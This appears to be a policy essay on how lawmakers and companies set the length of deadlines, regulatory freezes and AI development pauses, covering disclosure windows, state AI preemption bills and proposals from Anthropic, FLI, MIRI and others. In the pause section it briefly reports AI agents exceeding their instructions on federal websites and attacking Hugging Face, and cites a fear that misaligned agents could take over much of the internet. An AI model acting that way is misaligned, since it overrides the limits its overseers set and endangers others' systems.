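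In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) treat deadlines as a way for Congress to control when agencies act rather than what they decide. They found that deadlines sped up rule-making only modestly. Agencies working to a deadline were also more likely to skip the usual public comments before issuing a rule, much as the FDA reduced its use of advisory committees. Officials who cannot get more time save it on the steps that outsiders are least able to insist on.

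Congress can reinforce a deadline with penalties, and people harmed by a delay can sue if the law requires the agency to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. A court can order an agency to decide but cannot give it the staff to do the work. Congress also sets many deadlines at once. Mastrodimos (2023) cites a 1984 hazardous waste law that gave the EPA at least 44.

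Before setting a deadline, a drafter should check whether the agency can meet it by multiplying the expected number of cases by the work each one needs and comparing the result with the staff available. Suppose 400 applications arrive each year and each takes 20 weeks of one official's time. That is 8,000 weeks of work, which would require about 178 officials working 45 weeks a year. With only 100 officials, the agency can finish 225 applications a year, and the backlog grows by 175 every year. Extending the deadline from 90 days to 180 would help for a few months, but the agency would then miss the longer deadline too as the backlog kept growing.

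### Ninety days to repair a software flaw

The 90-day limit for repairing software flaws is a private deadline, set by the people who find the flaws. It is easier to judge than most official deadlines because Project Zero publishes repair times. Of the 346 flaws in its figures for 2019 to 2021, makers repaired 84% within 90 days and another 10% within a 14-day grace period, and exceeded both limits for about 5%. Security Magazine reported a higher rate of 97.7% in early 2020, perhaps because that figure included repairs made in the grace period.

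The average repair took 61 days, but this varied greatly between makers:

| Maker | Average repair time | Repaired within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 days | 96% |
| Google | 44 days | 95% |
| Apple | 69 days | 87% |
| Microsoft | 83 days | 76% |

Microsoft used the grace period for another 19% of its flaws. Its average of 83 days suggests that, much like the FDA, it was working to the deadline, whereas Linux evidently was not. Across all makers, the average fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, while the limit stayed at 90.

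These figures support a limit of about 90 days better than arguments from moderation or precedent could, but a shorter limit might still work. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has long used 45 days. Project Zero could try 45 days with a few willing companies and count how many fixes were late and how many broke something else.

AI has made the 90-day norm harder to keep because it can find flaws faster than people can repair them. Ninety days was long enough for a software maker with a security team and a manageable number of reports, but much of the world's software depends on free components that a few volunteers maintain. In late 2025 the volunteers behind FFmpeg, which plays and converts video, objected when Google's AI reported a flaw in their code for an obscure 1990s video game format. They repaired it, but complained that a very rich company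 was sending them work with a deadline and offering neither money nor a repair.

Other volunteers have changed their rules. The maintainer of libxml2, a component that reads structured data, announced in June 2025 that he would no longer keep reported flaws secret while he fixed them. The curl project, whose software transfers data over the internet, stopped paying for reports in January 2026 after receiving a large number of worthless ones written with AI. Time spent sorting false reports from real ones comes out of the same 90 days.

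The 90-day limit is still in use. Anthropic adopted it for flaws that its models find, and waits up to 45 more days before publishing technical details. A familiar limit is even more useful when there are thousands of reports.

But the deadline applies to each flaw separately, even when one maintainer has to repair many at once. A maintainer who can repair ten flaws a month and receives 100 on the same day will have repaired about 30 when the deadline arrives, and the other 70 will become public unrepaired. Extending the deadline to 300 days would in theory leave time to repair them all, but it would also expose users for longer to attackers who have similar AI tools and may find the same flaws.

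A better remedy is to limit how many reports are sent at once. A company that finds 100 flaws could send the ten most dangerous first, propose a repair for each, and start the deadline for the next ten as the maintainer finishes. The less serious flaws would wait longer, but the dangerous ones could keep a deadline of 90 days or less.

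## Setting the term of a freeze on regulation: internet taxes, spaceflight and state AI laws

A regulatory freeze stops regulators or legislators from acting before a certain date, whereas a review deadline makes a regulator act by one. The length of a freeze should depend on how long it takes to learn which rules are worth having. The two best-known American freezes outlasted their original terms, and in 2025 Congress rejected a third, which would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

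### What people can learn during a freeze

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" for AI in May 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Thierer (2024) argues that it would let companies, especially small ones and open-source developers, experiment before regulation became too expensive for them. It would also give legislators time to find out which problems needed new rules. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply to AI.

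Fifty sets of state rules would also be harder to follow than one. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, count more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states, but most bills never pass, so the count overstates the problem. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the strictest state proposals failed, while the ones that became law were modest and matched what companies already do.

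Colorado's experience supports Thierer better. In 2024 the state passed a comprehensive AI law, which Governor Jared Polis signed despite worrying about a patchwork of state rules. A federal court blocked the law in April 2026, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), and the state has since replaced it with a narrower one. Colorado's legislators evidently regretted their first attempt, but they corrected it in about two years without a freeze.

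Opponents reply that a freeze would leave people unprotected while it lasts. The state laws at risk in 2025 included bans on AI-generated sexual images of real people and limits on landlords' use of algorithms to set rents. A freeze also keeps legislators from learning what a rule would cost or whether it would prevent harm, because nobody is allowed to enforce one. They can only watch how the technology develops without special rules.

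Events since 2025 favour the opponents on this point. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that two members of Congress copied parts of it almost word for word when they drafted a national law in June 2026. Under the proposed freeze, California could not have enforced its law, and Congress would have had no working example to copy.

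### Three years without new internet taxes, then forever

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. It also barred them from taxing online purchases more heavily than the same purchases in a shop, or taxing one purchase twice. States that already taxed internet access could continue to do so.

The three-year term was partly a compromise. According to the Hawaii Free Press, the ban was meant to be permanent until negotiators made it temporary. The term also left time for a commission, created by the act, to study taxes on online trade and for Congress to respond. The commission had 18 months to report, which left Congress about 18 more to legislate. It reported in April 2000, but its members were too divided to reach the two-thirds majority that the act required for formal recommendations.

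Congress then extended the ban eight times before making it permanent, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* records.

| When Congress acted | New end date | Main reason for the term |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | November 2003 | No agreement on whether states could make distant online shops collect sales tax |
| December 2004 | November 2007 | Compromise between the House, which wanted a permanent ban, and senators worried about state revenue |
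| October 2007 | November 2014 | Compromise between the House's four years and senators who wanted a permanent ban |
| 2014 and 2015 | Several dates, the last in October 2016 | The calendar of spending bills; the sales tax dispute continued |
| February 2016 | None | Senate leaders promised to deal with sales tax separately |

None of these extensions depended on a finding about how taxes affect internet use. Supporters said the ban made access cheaper for poorer households, while the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End, Not Extend, the Ban on State and Local Taxation* argued that states should decide whether to tax internet access. According to The Tax Adviser (2015), Congress spent months before the 2007 extension on hearings and debates over whether to extend the ban, make it permanent or let it end. It extended the ban for seven years and had much the same argument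 again in 2014.

The original commission was a good idea, but it had to settle a dispute about money and state powers, and more time did not bring the two sides closer. The ban also became harder to end, because letting it lapse would have looked like allowing a new tax on every household's internet bill. Congress still let it lapse twice. The second lapse lasted 13 months, but Congress backdated the next extension to cover it.

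Supporters of an AI freeze often credit the internet tax ban with the growth of the American internet. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told a hearing in May 2025 that by 2000 the country had enjoyed five straight years of record productivity gains and investment growth. Most of those years came before the ban. Home internet use was already rising quickly too, from 18% of households in 1997 to 26% in 1998, according to the Census Bureau. The ban may have helped, but these figures can't show by how much.

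### Eight years of spaceflight rules on hold, before the passengers arrived

The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 was meant to protect another young industry. The private craft SpaceShipOne had just reached space for the first time, and several companies hoped to sell short trips to tourists. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could still regulate launches to protect people on the ground, but for eight years, until December 2012, it could not write general safety rules for the people on board. Companies had to warn passengers in writing about the risks and tell them that the government had not certified the craft as safe.

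The argument for waiting was sound because the companies were trying very different designs, and rules based on one might have blocked a safer one. Congress also included an exception that let the FAA restrict a design or practice after it had killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to doing so. Congress didn't explain in the act why the bar should last eight years.

No tourist flights took place under the new law during the eight years. Congress extended the freeze in February 2012 because the FAA still had almost no flights to learn from. It chose 1 October 2015 as the new end date because the same law funded the FAA through 30 September.

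In 2014 a spacecraft broke up on a test flight, killing one of its pilots. Spaceflight companies had still not flown any paying passengers, and in 2015 they asked for more time. The House voted to extend the freeze on regulation to the end of 2025, and the Senate voted to extend it to 2020. The two chambers settled on October 2023, close to the midpoint between their dates.

The first paying passenger on one of these new craft flew in July 2021, more than 16 years after the original act. By 2023 there was some experience to draw on, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, advised letting the bar expire. The industry replied that it had flown too few people for the FAA to write good rules. Congress extended the bar for a few months at a time while it worked on a new FAA law, which moved the expiry date to 1 January 2028.

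The companies were probably right in 2012 that the FAA had learned too little, but that shows Congress should have measured the term in flights, not years. Regulators learn about safety from flights, and the number of years was only a guess at how soon those would happen. Congress could have ended the bar after, say, 100 flights with paying passengers, or on a fixed later date if the industry grew slowly. Companies might have held back flights to delay the rules, but they would have lost the ticket sales.

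### Ten years for state AI laws

In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, which he sent to a House committee in April 2025, Thierer (2025) offers the internet and spaceflight freezes as models for AI. But he doesn't specify a number of years there or in his original proposal. The House version also differed from his idea in that it bound only the states, whereas he had wanted to limit new federal rules as well.

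The ten-year figure appeared on 8 May 2025, when Cruz asked a panel of technology executives whether they would support "a 10-year learning period" for the states. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he wasn't sure what that meant but would like a single, light federal approach. Three days later, House Republicans published a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law specific to AI for ten years after enactment. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traces the idea back through Cruz to Thierer.

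The House passed the bill on 22 May. In the Senate, Cruz made the freeze a condition of federal broadband money, so a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the funds. On 29 June he and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to cut the term to five years and exempt some laws, including ones on child safety. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day because she thought it would still stop states from protecting children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

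Blackburn's objection was about which laws the freeze covered and the lack of any federal law to replace them, so halving the term had not met it. She seemed to find five years without those protections unacceptable too.

### Where the number ten came from

The budget rules are a poor explanation for the freeze's ten-year term. The freeze was part of a budget bill, and Congress plans its budgets over ten years, but at most this made ten years a familiar length. Frazier and Thierer explain that the freeze was at risk under the Senate's Byrd rule because it had little or nothing to do with the budget. A three-year freeze would have faced the same objection. The budget window closed on 30 September 2034, while a freeze lasting ten years from enactment would have run into July 2035. Cruz also said he would put a ten-year freeze in a separate AI bill, which would not have been subject to the budget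 rules.

*Precedent* is a more likely explanation, but only because Cruz had the precedent wrong. At the hearing on 8 May, he proposed ten years for AI and said that Congress had enacted a "ten-year internet tax moratorium" in 1998. The real term was three years, and no extension ran for ten. He may have taken the number from his mistaken account, or he may already have wanted ten years and misremembered the history to match. The correct precedent would have been three years, or eight if he had followed the spaceflight act.

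There is also some evidence that the sponsors proposed ten years expecting to settle for less. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the freeze, told the House committee that "No one wants this to go on for ten years." Polis, the Colorado governor, also supported it but preferred two to four years, according to his spokesman. The sponsors accepted five years when they needed votes, and a year later Obernolte put his name to a draft with three. This fits with having asked for more than they needed, but sponsors who wanted the full ten years might have retreated in the same way, and nobody has published an earlier draft or a memo that would show what they planned.

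The record therefore supports two explanations for the length of the AI freeze, a mistaken precedent and room for bargaining, better than it supports the budget rules, but it proves neither. No sponsor published an estimate of how long legislators would need to learn about AI, or a list of what they should learn.

### Too long for AI, or a limit nobody expected to reach

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, objected that AI was advancing far too quickly for a ten-year freeze. He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". In the same article, which is quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, he added that without a plan for federal rules, a freeze would leave people with no protection from either the states or Congress.

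He was soon proved right about the pace. In April 2026, nine months after the Senate vote, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock, the White House, which had dismissed such risks for months, then set up a voluntary programme to test new models and considered licensing them. A freeze enacted in July 2025 would still have had more than nine years to run.

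Rapid change is also a reason to distrust rules written today, as Thierer would point out. It favours short terms for both rules and freezes, so it is a stronger argument against the ten-year term than against having a freeze.

Obernolte replied that Congress would act long before the ten years were up. He said it needed to "get its act together" and pass a national law to replace the freeze. On this view, ten years was only an outer limit. But a distant deadline removes much of the pressure to act. Companies that preferred to have no AI rules could have opposed every federal bill and kept the freeze until 2035. With a two-year freeze, they would have needed a deal with Congress before the states regained their powers.

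Supporters could reply that Congress is slow even with a deadline, as the internet tax ban showed, and that companies would have faced new uncertainty every two years. A longer term does give companies certainty. But if the purpose is to give Congress time to pass a federal law, the drafters should say how long that will take and what report or draft is due along the way. The House text of 2025 had nothing like the 1998 act's commission, which had a deadline. When the European Union postponed its high-risk rules, legislators had at least already written them.

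### Two-year waivers in the SANDBOX Act

Cruz introduced his separate bill, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. Unlike his earlier plan, it dealt with federal rules and left state laws alone. An AI company could ask the White House science office for a waiver from a federal rule that hindered its product. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

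This ten-year limit is easier to defend than the one in the budget bill because officials could refuse to renew a waiver if the product had caused harm, and because each waiver would cover only one company and particular rules. But ten years is much longer than most of the regulatory sandboxes described earlier, which mostly last between three months and two years. A company that has operated under a waiver for ten years is not really taking part in an experiment anymore. By then, officials should have decided whether to change the rule for everyone.

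The bill had not become law by June 2026. That month, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that Congress had considered many AI bills, including some on sandboxes, but had made little progress towards enacting them.

### The three-year draft of 2026

After the Senate vote, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to identify states that should lose broadband money. According to Jung, only the Justice Department met the agencies' deadline of 11 March 2026. The White House then asked Congress for a law.

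In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how AI models are developed, but not how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to override laws such as California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

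The sponsors gave no public calculation for the three-year term, but it would have suited the audits fairly well. Developers would have had to hire an auditor within a year and repeat the audit every six months, so Congress could have seen several rounds of reports before the freeze ended. The federal duties would have remained in force afterwards, and companies that wanted to avoid state rules as well would have had to make their case to Congress again.

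Critics still thought three years was too long. More than 200 state legislators, almost equally divided between the parties, asked Congress to remove the freeze because it would limit what they could do while AI was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Bullock liked the federal safety rules but objected that the draft would also block the laws states would pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expected states to pass laws that were politically impossible in 2026 as the risks became harder to deny. He also feared that Congress, which finds it much harder than the states to pass such laws, would leave the 2026 rules in place indefinitely. The expiry date would have reduced this danger, but three years could still have covered several generations of models.

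### A permanent limit in the FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers less than the June draft but has no expiry date for the limit on states. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new duties on developers to address catastrophic risks by publishing safety information, undergoing outside audits or reporting incidents. They could still regulate how people use AI and pass laws to protect children.

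| Proposal | What it would limit | Term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Almost all state laws specific to AI | 10 years | Senate removed it |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | The same, with more exceptions | 5 years | Collapsed before the vote |
| SANDBOX Act, September 2025 | Federal rules, for one company at a time | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | Not law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | State laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Sponsors replaced part of it with the FRONTIER Act |
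| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State rules on three kinds of safety duty | No end date | In House committees |

A permanent limit on state rules is easier to justify when federal rules cover the same subject. It is then a decision about which level of government should regulate, rather than a learning period. Bullock had called this exchange of state rules for federal ones a very reasonable compromise, provided that Congress overrode only the state rules it was replacing.

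The start date is a bigger weakness. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that states would lose their powers immediately, while the market for federal auditors would take years to build. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors, but American agencies often miss such deadlines. Congress could close the gap with a sunrise clause that kept state audit rules in force until licensed auditors had begun work.

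The bill sets much stricter time limits on the government's own emergency powers. The Commerce Department could stop a developer from releasing or using a model if it found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and officials could renew a final order only with a new finding. The sponsors could have required Congress to reconsider the limit on states too, for example every three years.

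The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action. Cruz has been negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator. That bill would also override state AI laws. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that the three had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

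## Choosing the length of a pause in AI development

While Congress debated how long to bar states from regulating AI, others proposed stopping or slowing AI developers. The proposed periods range from six weeks to several decades, and some proposals have no end date.

A pause should last at least as long as safety work is estimated to take, but end before rivals who keep going are expected to catch up. Proposals for a pause rarely include figures for both periods.

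### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities by predicting huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage about the delay. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He also wanted better security for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them has the model. No incident had prompted the delay.

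Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety work. Even if they stay for only six weeks, they will contribute at least 600 person-weeks.

January is better understood as a review date than an end date. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic will judge its own progress, but the outside evaluators it has given "employee-like access", such as the research group METR, could check that judgement more easily if the company wrote down beforehand which tests the new security has to pass.

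Amodei defended the length by calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The comparison suggests how long Anthropic thought it could wait, but it doesn't explain why the security and alignment work should take six weeks rather than four or ten. Part of the six weeks also falls in the Christmas holidays.

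### How six weeks can shrink to two or three days

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The estimate is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. A company that lacks a new model for six weeks loses only the extra speed the model would have given it. If the new model would have made Anthropic's research 7% faster, the company would lose about three days of research over the 42 days. It can still use its existing models as research assistants and improve them through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to carry out tasks.

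Researchers also keep finding better training methods during a pause. A run that starts in January can use everything they have discovered since November, so it makes up some of the lost time. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe the same problem with a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for a common limit on how well pretrained models may predict text. Under this limit, companies would accumulate unused improvements and could catch up quickly once it ended. The three also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that does research better than people. They still favour the limit because a temporary slowdown provides time, which they consider worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good.

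Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks. Releasing a product weeks late may seriously hurt a company whose rivals are only months behind, even if its research has hardly slowed. But if so, Anthropic has also lost little of its technical lead, and could delay for longer than the comparison with rivals suggests. The two to three days also don't measure what Anthropic achieves during the delay. If its staff make the weights much harder to steal before there is a more dangerous model to protect, the delay will have been useful even though it barely changes when such models arrive.

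Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage, though shares rise for many reasons.

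Two months earlier, OpenAI had chosen a condition instead of a date. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company stopped training its latest models in September after its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It had also stopped in July, after its agents carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. A condition makes sense when a company has found a particular fault and doesn't yet know how long it will take to fix. However, only OpenAI knows when it is confident, so outsiders can't check whether the condition has been met, as they can with a January end date.

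### At least six months

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that outside auditors would enforce. They were also to work with governments on new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability rules and public funding for safety research.

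Nobody seems to have expected this work to fit into six months. Nine days after the letter, Future of Life Institute staff wrote in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that the work would "undoubtedly take longer". They hoped the letter and the pause would help create the political will to do it. To people who feared that other countries would overtake the United States, they replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. They didn't say how large the lead was, so the same argument could have supported a pause of four or eight months.

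Those who proposed the pause in AI development cited the Asilomar moratorium to show that scientists had stopped dangerous research before. It lasted seven months, but they did not present it as the basis for the length they proposed.

The six-month length is best explained as a signal. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the more than 30,000 people who signed the letter, said later that he had wanted to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. Six months sounds serious, but it is short enough for people to sign without deciding whether they want AI development to stop for years.

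The companies did not pause. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) listed hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act and polls in which most Americans favoured a slowdown. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, complained of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up.

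Aguirre could by then point to three larger results: an executive order by President Biden on safety testing, a declaration by 28 countries at the first AI safety summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. All three came after September 2023, when a pause of exactly six months would have ended. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will not apply until December 2027, more than four and a half years after the letter. The letter may have contributed to these steps and so succeeded as a signal, but six months was far too short for the work it listed.

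Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". This is a fair objection to the research part of the letter but a weaker one to the rest, since governments could have written liability rules or begun tracking computing power without waiting for stronger models.

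### An extra year or two

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. He writes that current models are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He changed his mind about the value of extra time in September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

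Amodei wants companies to keep training models, but slowly enough that dangerous capabilities arrive a year or two later than they otherwise would. Such a delay is hard to check, because it has to be measured against a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. It also can't be inferred from the length of a restriction. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to test one of his proposals, a wait before companies use each new model for research. They found that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, and concluded that his proposals, in their current form, would not provide the extra year or two.

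If Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, they cannot slow down by a year or two without losing the lead, unless China slows down too or the lead grows. He lists coordination with China as the last of his three steps, after outside evaluators and agreement among democracies, and says it may be much harder to achieve. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on AI chips, which could lengthen the lead.

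Lifland thinks a pause of a year or two is too short, because he doesn't believe researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years, and therefore probably a deal with China. He argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. It should resume only if negotiations fail, and then as slowly as it can without losing to China.

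In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

This disagreement is mainly about how difficult alignment is, which neither man can measure. Amodei's year or two and Lifland's many years are both estimates for a task that nobody has completed. Unlike a signal, these estimates could change with evidence. Amodei would have reason to ask for a longer pause if alignment methods that worked on one generation of models failed on the next, and Lifland could accept a shorter one if those methods kept working as models became much more capable.

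Amodei also supports pauses that end when a condition is met. He would let the government block the training or use of models above certain capability levels until their safety and security had improved to match. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers this to limiting companies' computing power for research, because a company could end its pause by building safer technology. A federal standards centre could decide when a pause is needed, but Lifland warns that decisions to block models will involve contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

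### Fitting the plan to the time available

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, approaches the question from the other direction. He starts with how much time politics will allow and asks what safety researchers should do with it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out the options:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
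|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, in close cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for the work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which uses up its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little |

The work changes with the time available. Ten years would allow heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled transition to very capable AI. With two to nine months, the company would aim to quickly hand the remaining safety work to AI systems it can trust, even if the arrangement is "janky". The small team in Plan D can only decide how to use the limited computing power it gets.

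These lengths reflect how much time people would be willing to give, and are weak evidence of how much is needed. Nine months may be all a company can spare and still be too short. The plans are useful to someone who cannot change the politics, such as a safety researcher at a company that will not wait longer. They are less useful to a legislator, who can change how much time is available and might treat Plan C as a recommendation.

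Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than the lower end of Plan C, and the company has not stopped its other research.

### Ten more years, until 2040

Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with five others. It describes a world that follows a Plan A, in which people delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The major powers also accept that each could destroy the others' computing power, which discourages any of them from breaking the agreement.

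In *AI 2040*, a post announcing the plan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. The plan therefore delays it by ten years. For the first five, development continues under the agreement so that researchers can study stronger models before the pause from 2035 to 2040.

Much more work went into the plan's date than into the letter's six months. Its supplements cover subjects such as verification, security and a research programme for alignment, so a critic can ask which part would take less time. But with a fixed date, the length of the delay depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Waiting until 2040 means a delay of 12 years if it would arrive in 2028, and five if it would arrive in 2035. The amount of safety work needed wouldn't necessarily change with the forecast.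 A negotiator who wanted ten years for research would do better to write ten years into the agreement and count from the day the restrictions begin.

The ten-year figure is also a round number, and Greenblatt's Plan A uses the same one. Nobody could estimate such a programme to the nearest year, so the rounding isn't a mistake, but the figure is better read as "about a decade".

The most common objection is that no such deal will happen. One reader on the blog Astral Codex Ten called the scenario a wish list, because it needs an American president with support from both parties to make a deal with China within three or four years. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that the scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and is plausible enough to aim for. Their reply has some merit, because a plan can show how much time the work needs even if governments are unlikely to provide it. A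 more specific worry is that, in Gan's model, a pause between two countries can fail within two years if both keep adding computing power.

### Halts without an end date

Some researchers think giving any number for the length of a pause would be misleading. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable AI until it can continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using today's safe applications.

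The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 took. This limit is much stricter than that of the six-month letter, which would have allowed training up to GPT-4's level. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how people use them. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. This would address the weakness in Anthropic's delay, because companies could not accumulate better methods during the halt and apply them all when it ended.

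The limit on training would no longer prevent dangerous systems if researchers learned to build them with a hundredth of the computing power. Scher and colleagues accept that such advances could weaken their agreement, and that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. The longer a halt lasts, the more it depends on the research ban, and research is harder to police than large data centres. Supporters therefore have a reason to want the safety work done quickly, even though they set no date.

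A week after the six-month letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in *Time* magazine for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. He had refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, or about 30 years.

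The comparison is weak evidence for 30 years. One field's past speed is a poor guide to another's, and AI itself could make safety research faster. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the number. In most fields, engineers learn from failures, whereas he expects the first serious failure of a superintelligent system to kill everyone. Researchers would have to succeed the first time, with no earlier attempts from which to estimate how long that takes.

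Critics reply that a halt with no end date could become permanent, as the whaling moratorium nearly has. They could add that each year of delay also postpones life-saving medical advances, which is why Bostrom's model seldom supports waiting for decades. Supporters can answer that a fixed date would be worse if the work were unfinished when it arrived, because companies would have prepared for the halt to end. A compromise would be to keep the halt in force by default but require a published report every two or three years on what researchers have solved and what remains. If several reports in a row showed no progress, governments would have to admit that they were imposing a ban and justify it as one.

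### No artificial suffering until 2050

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium for a different reason. He worries that conscious machines might suffer and that, because software is easy to copy, one mistake could create suffering on an enormous scale before anyone recognised it. His paper *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

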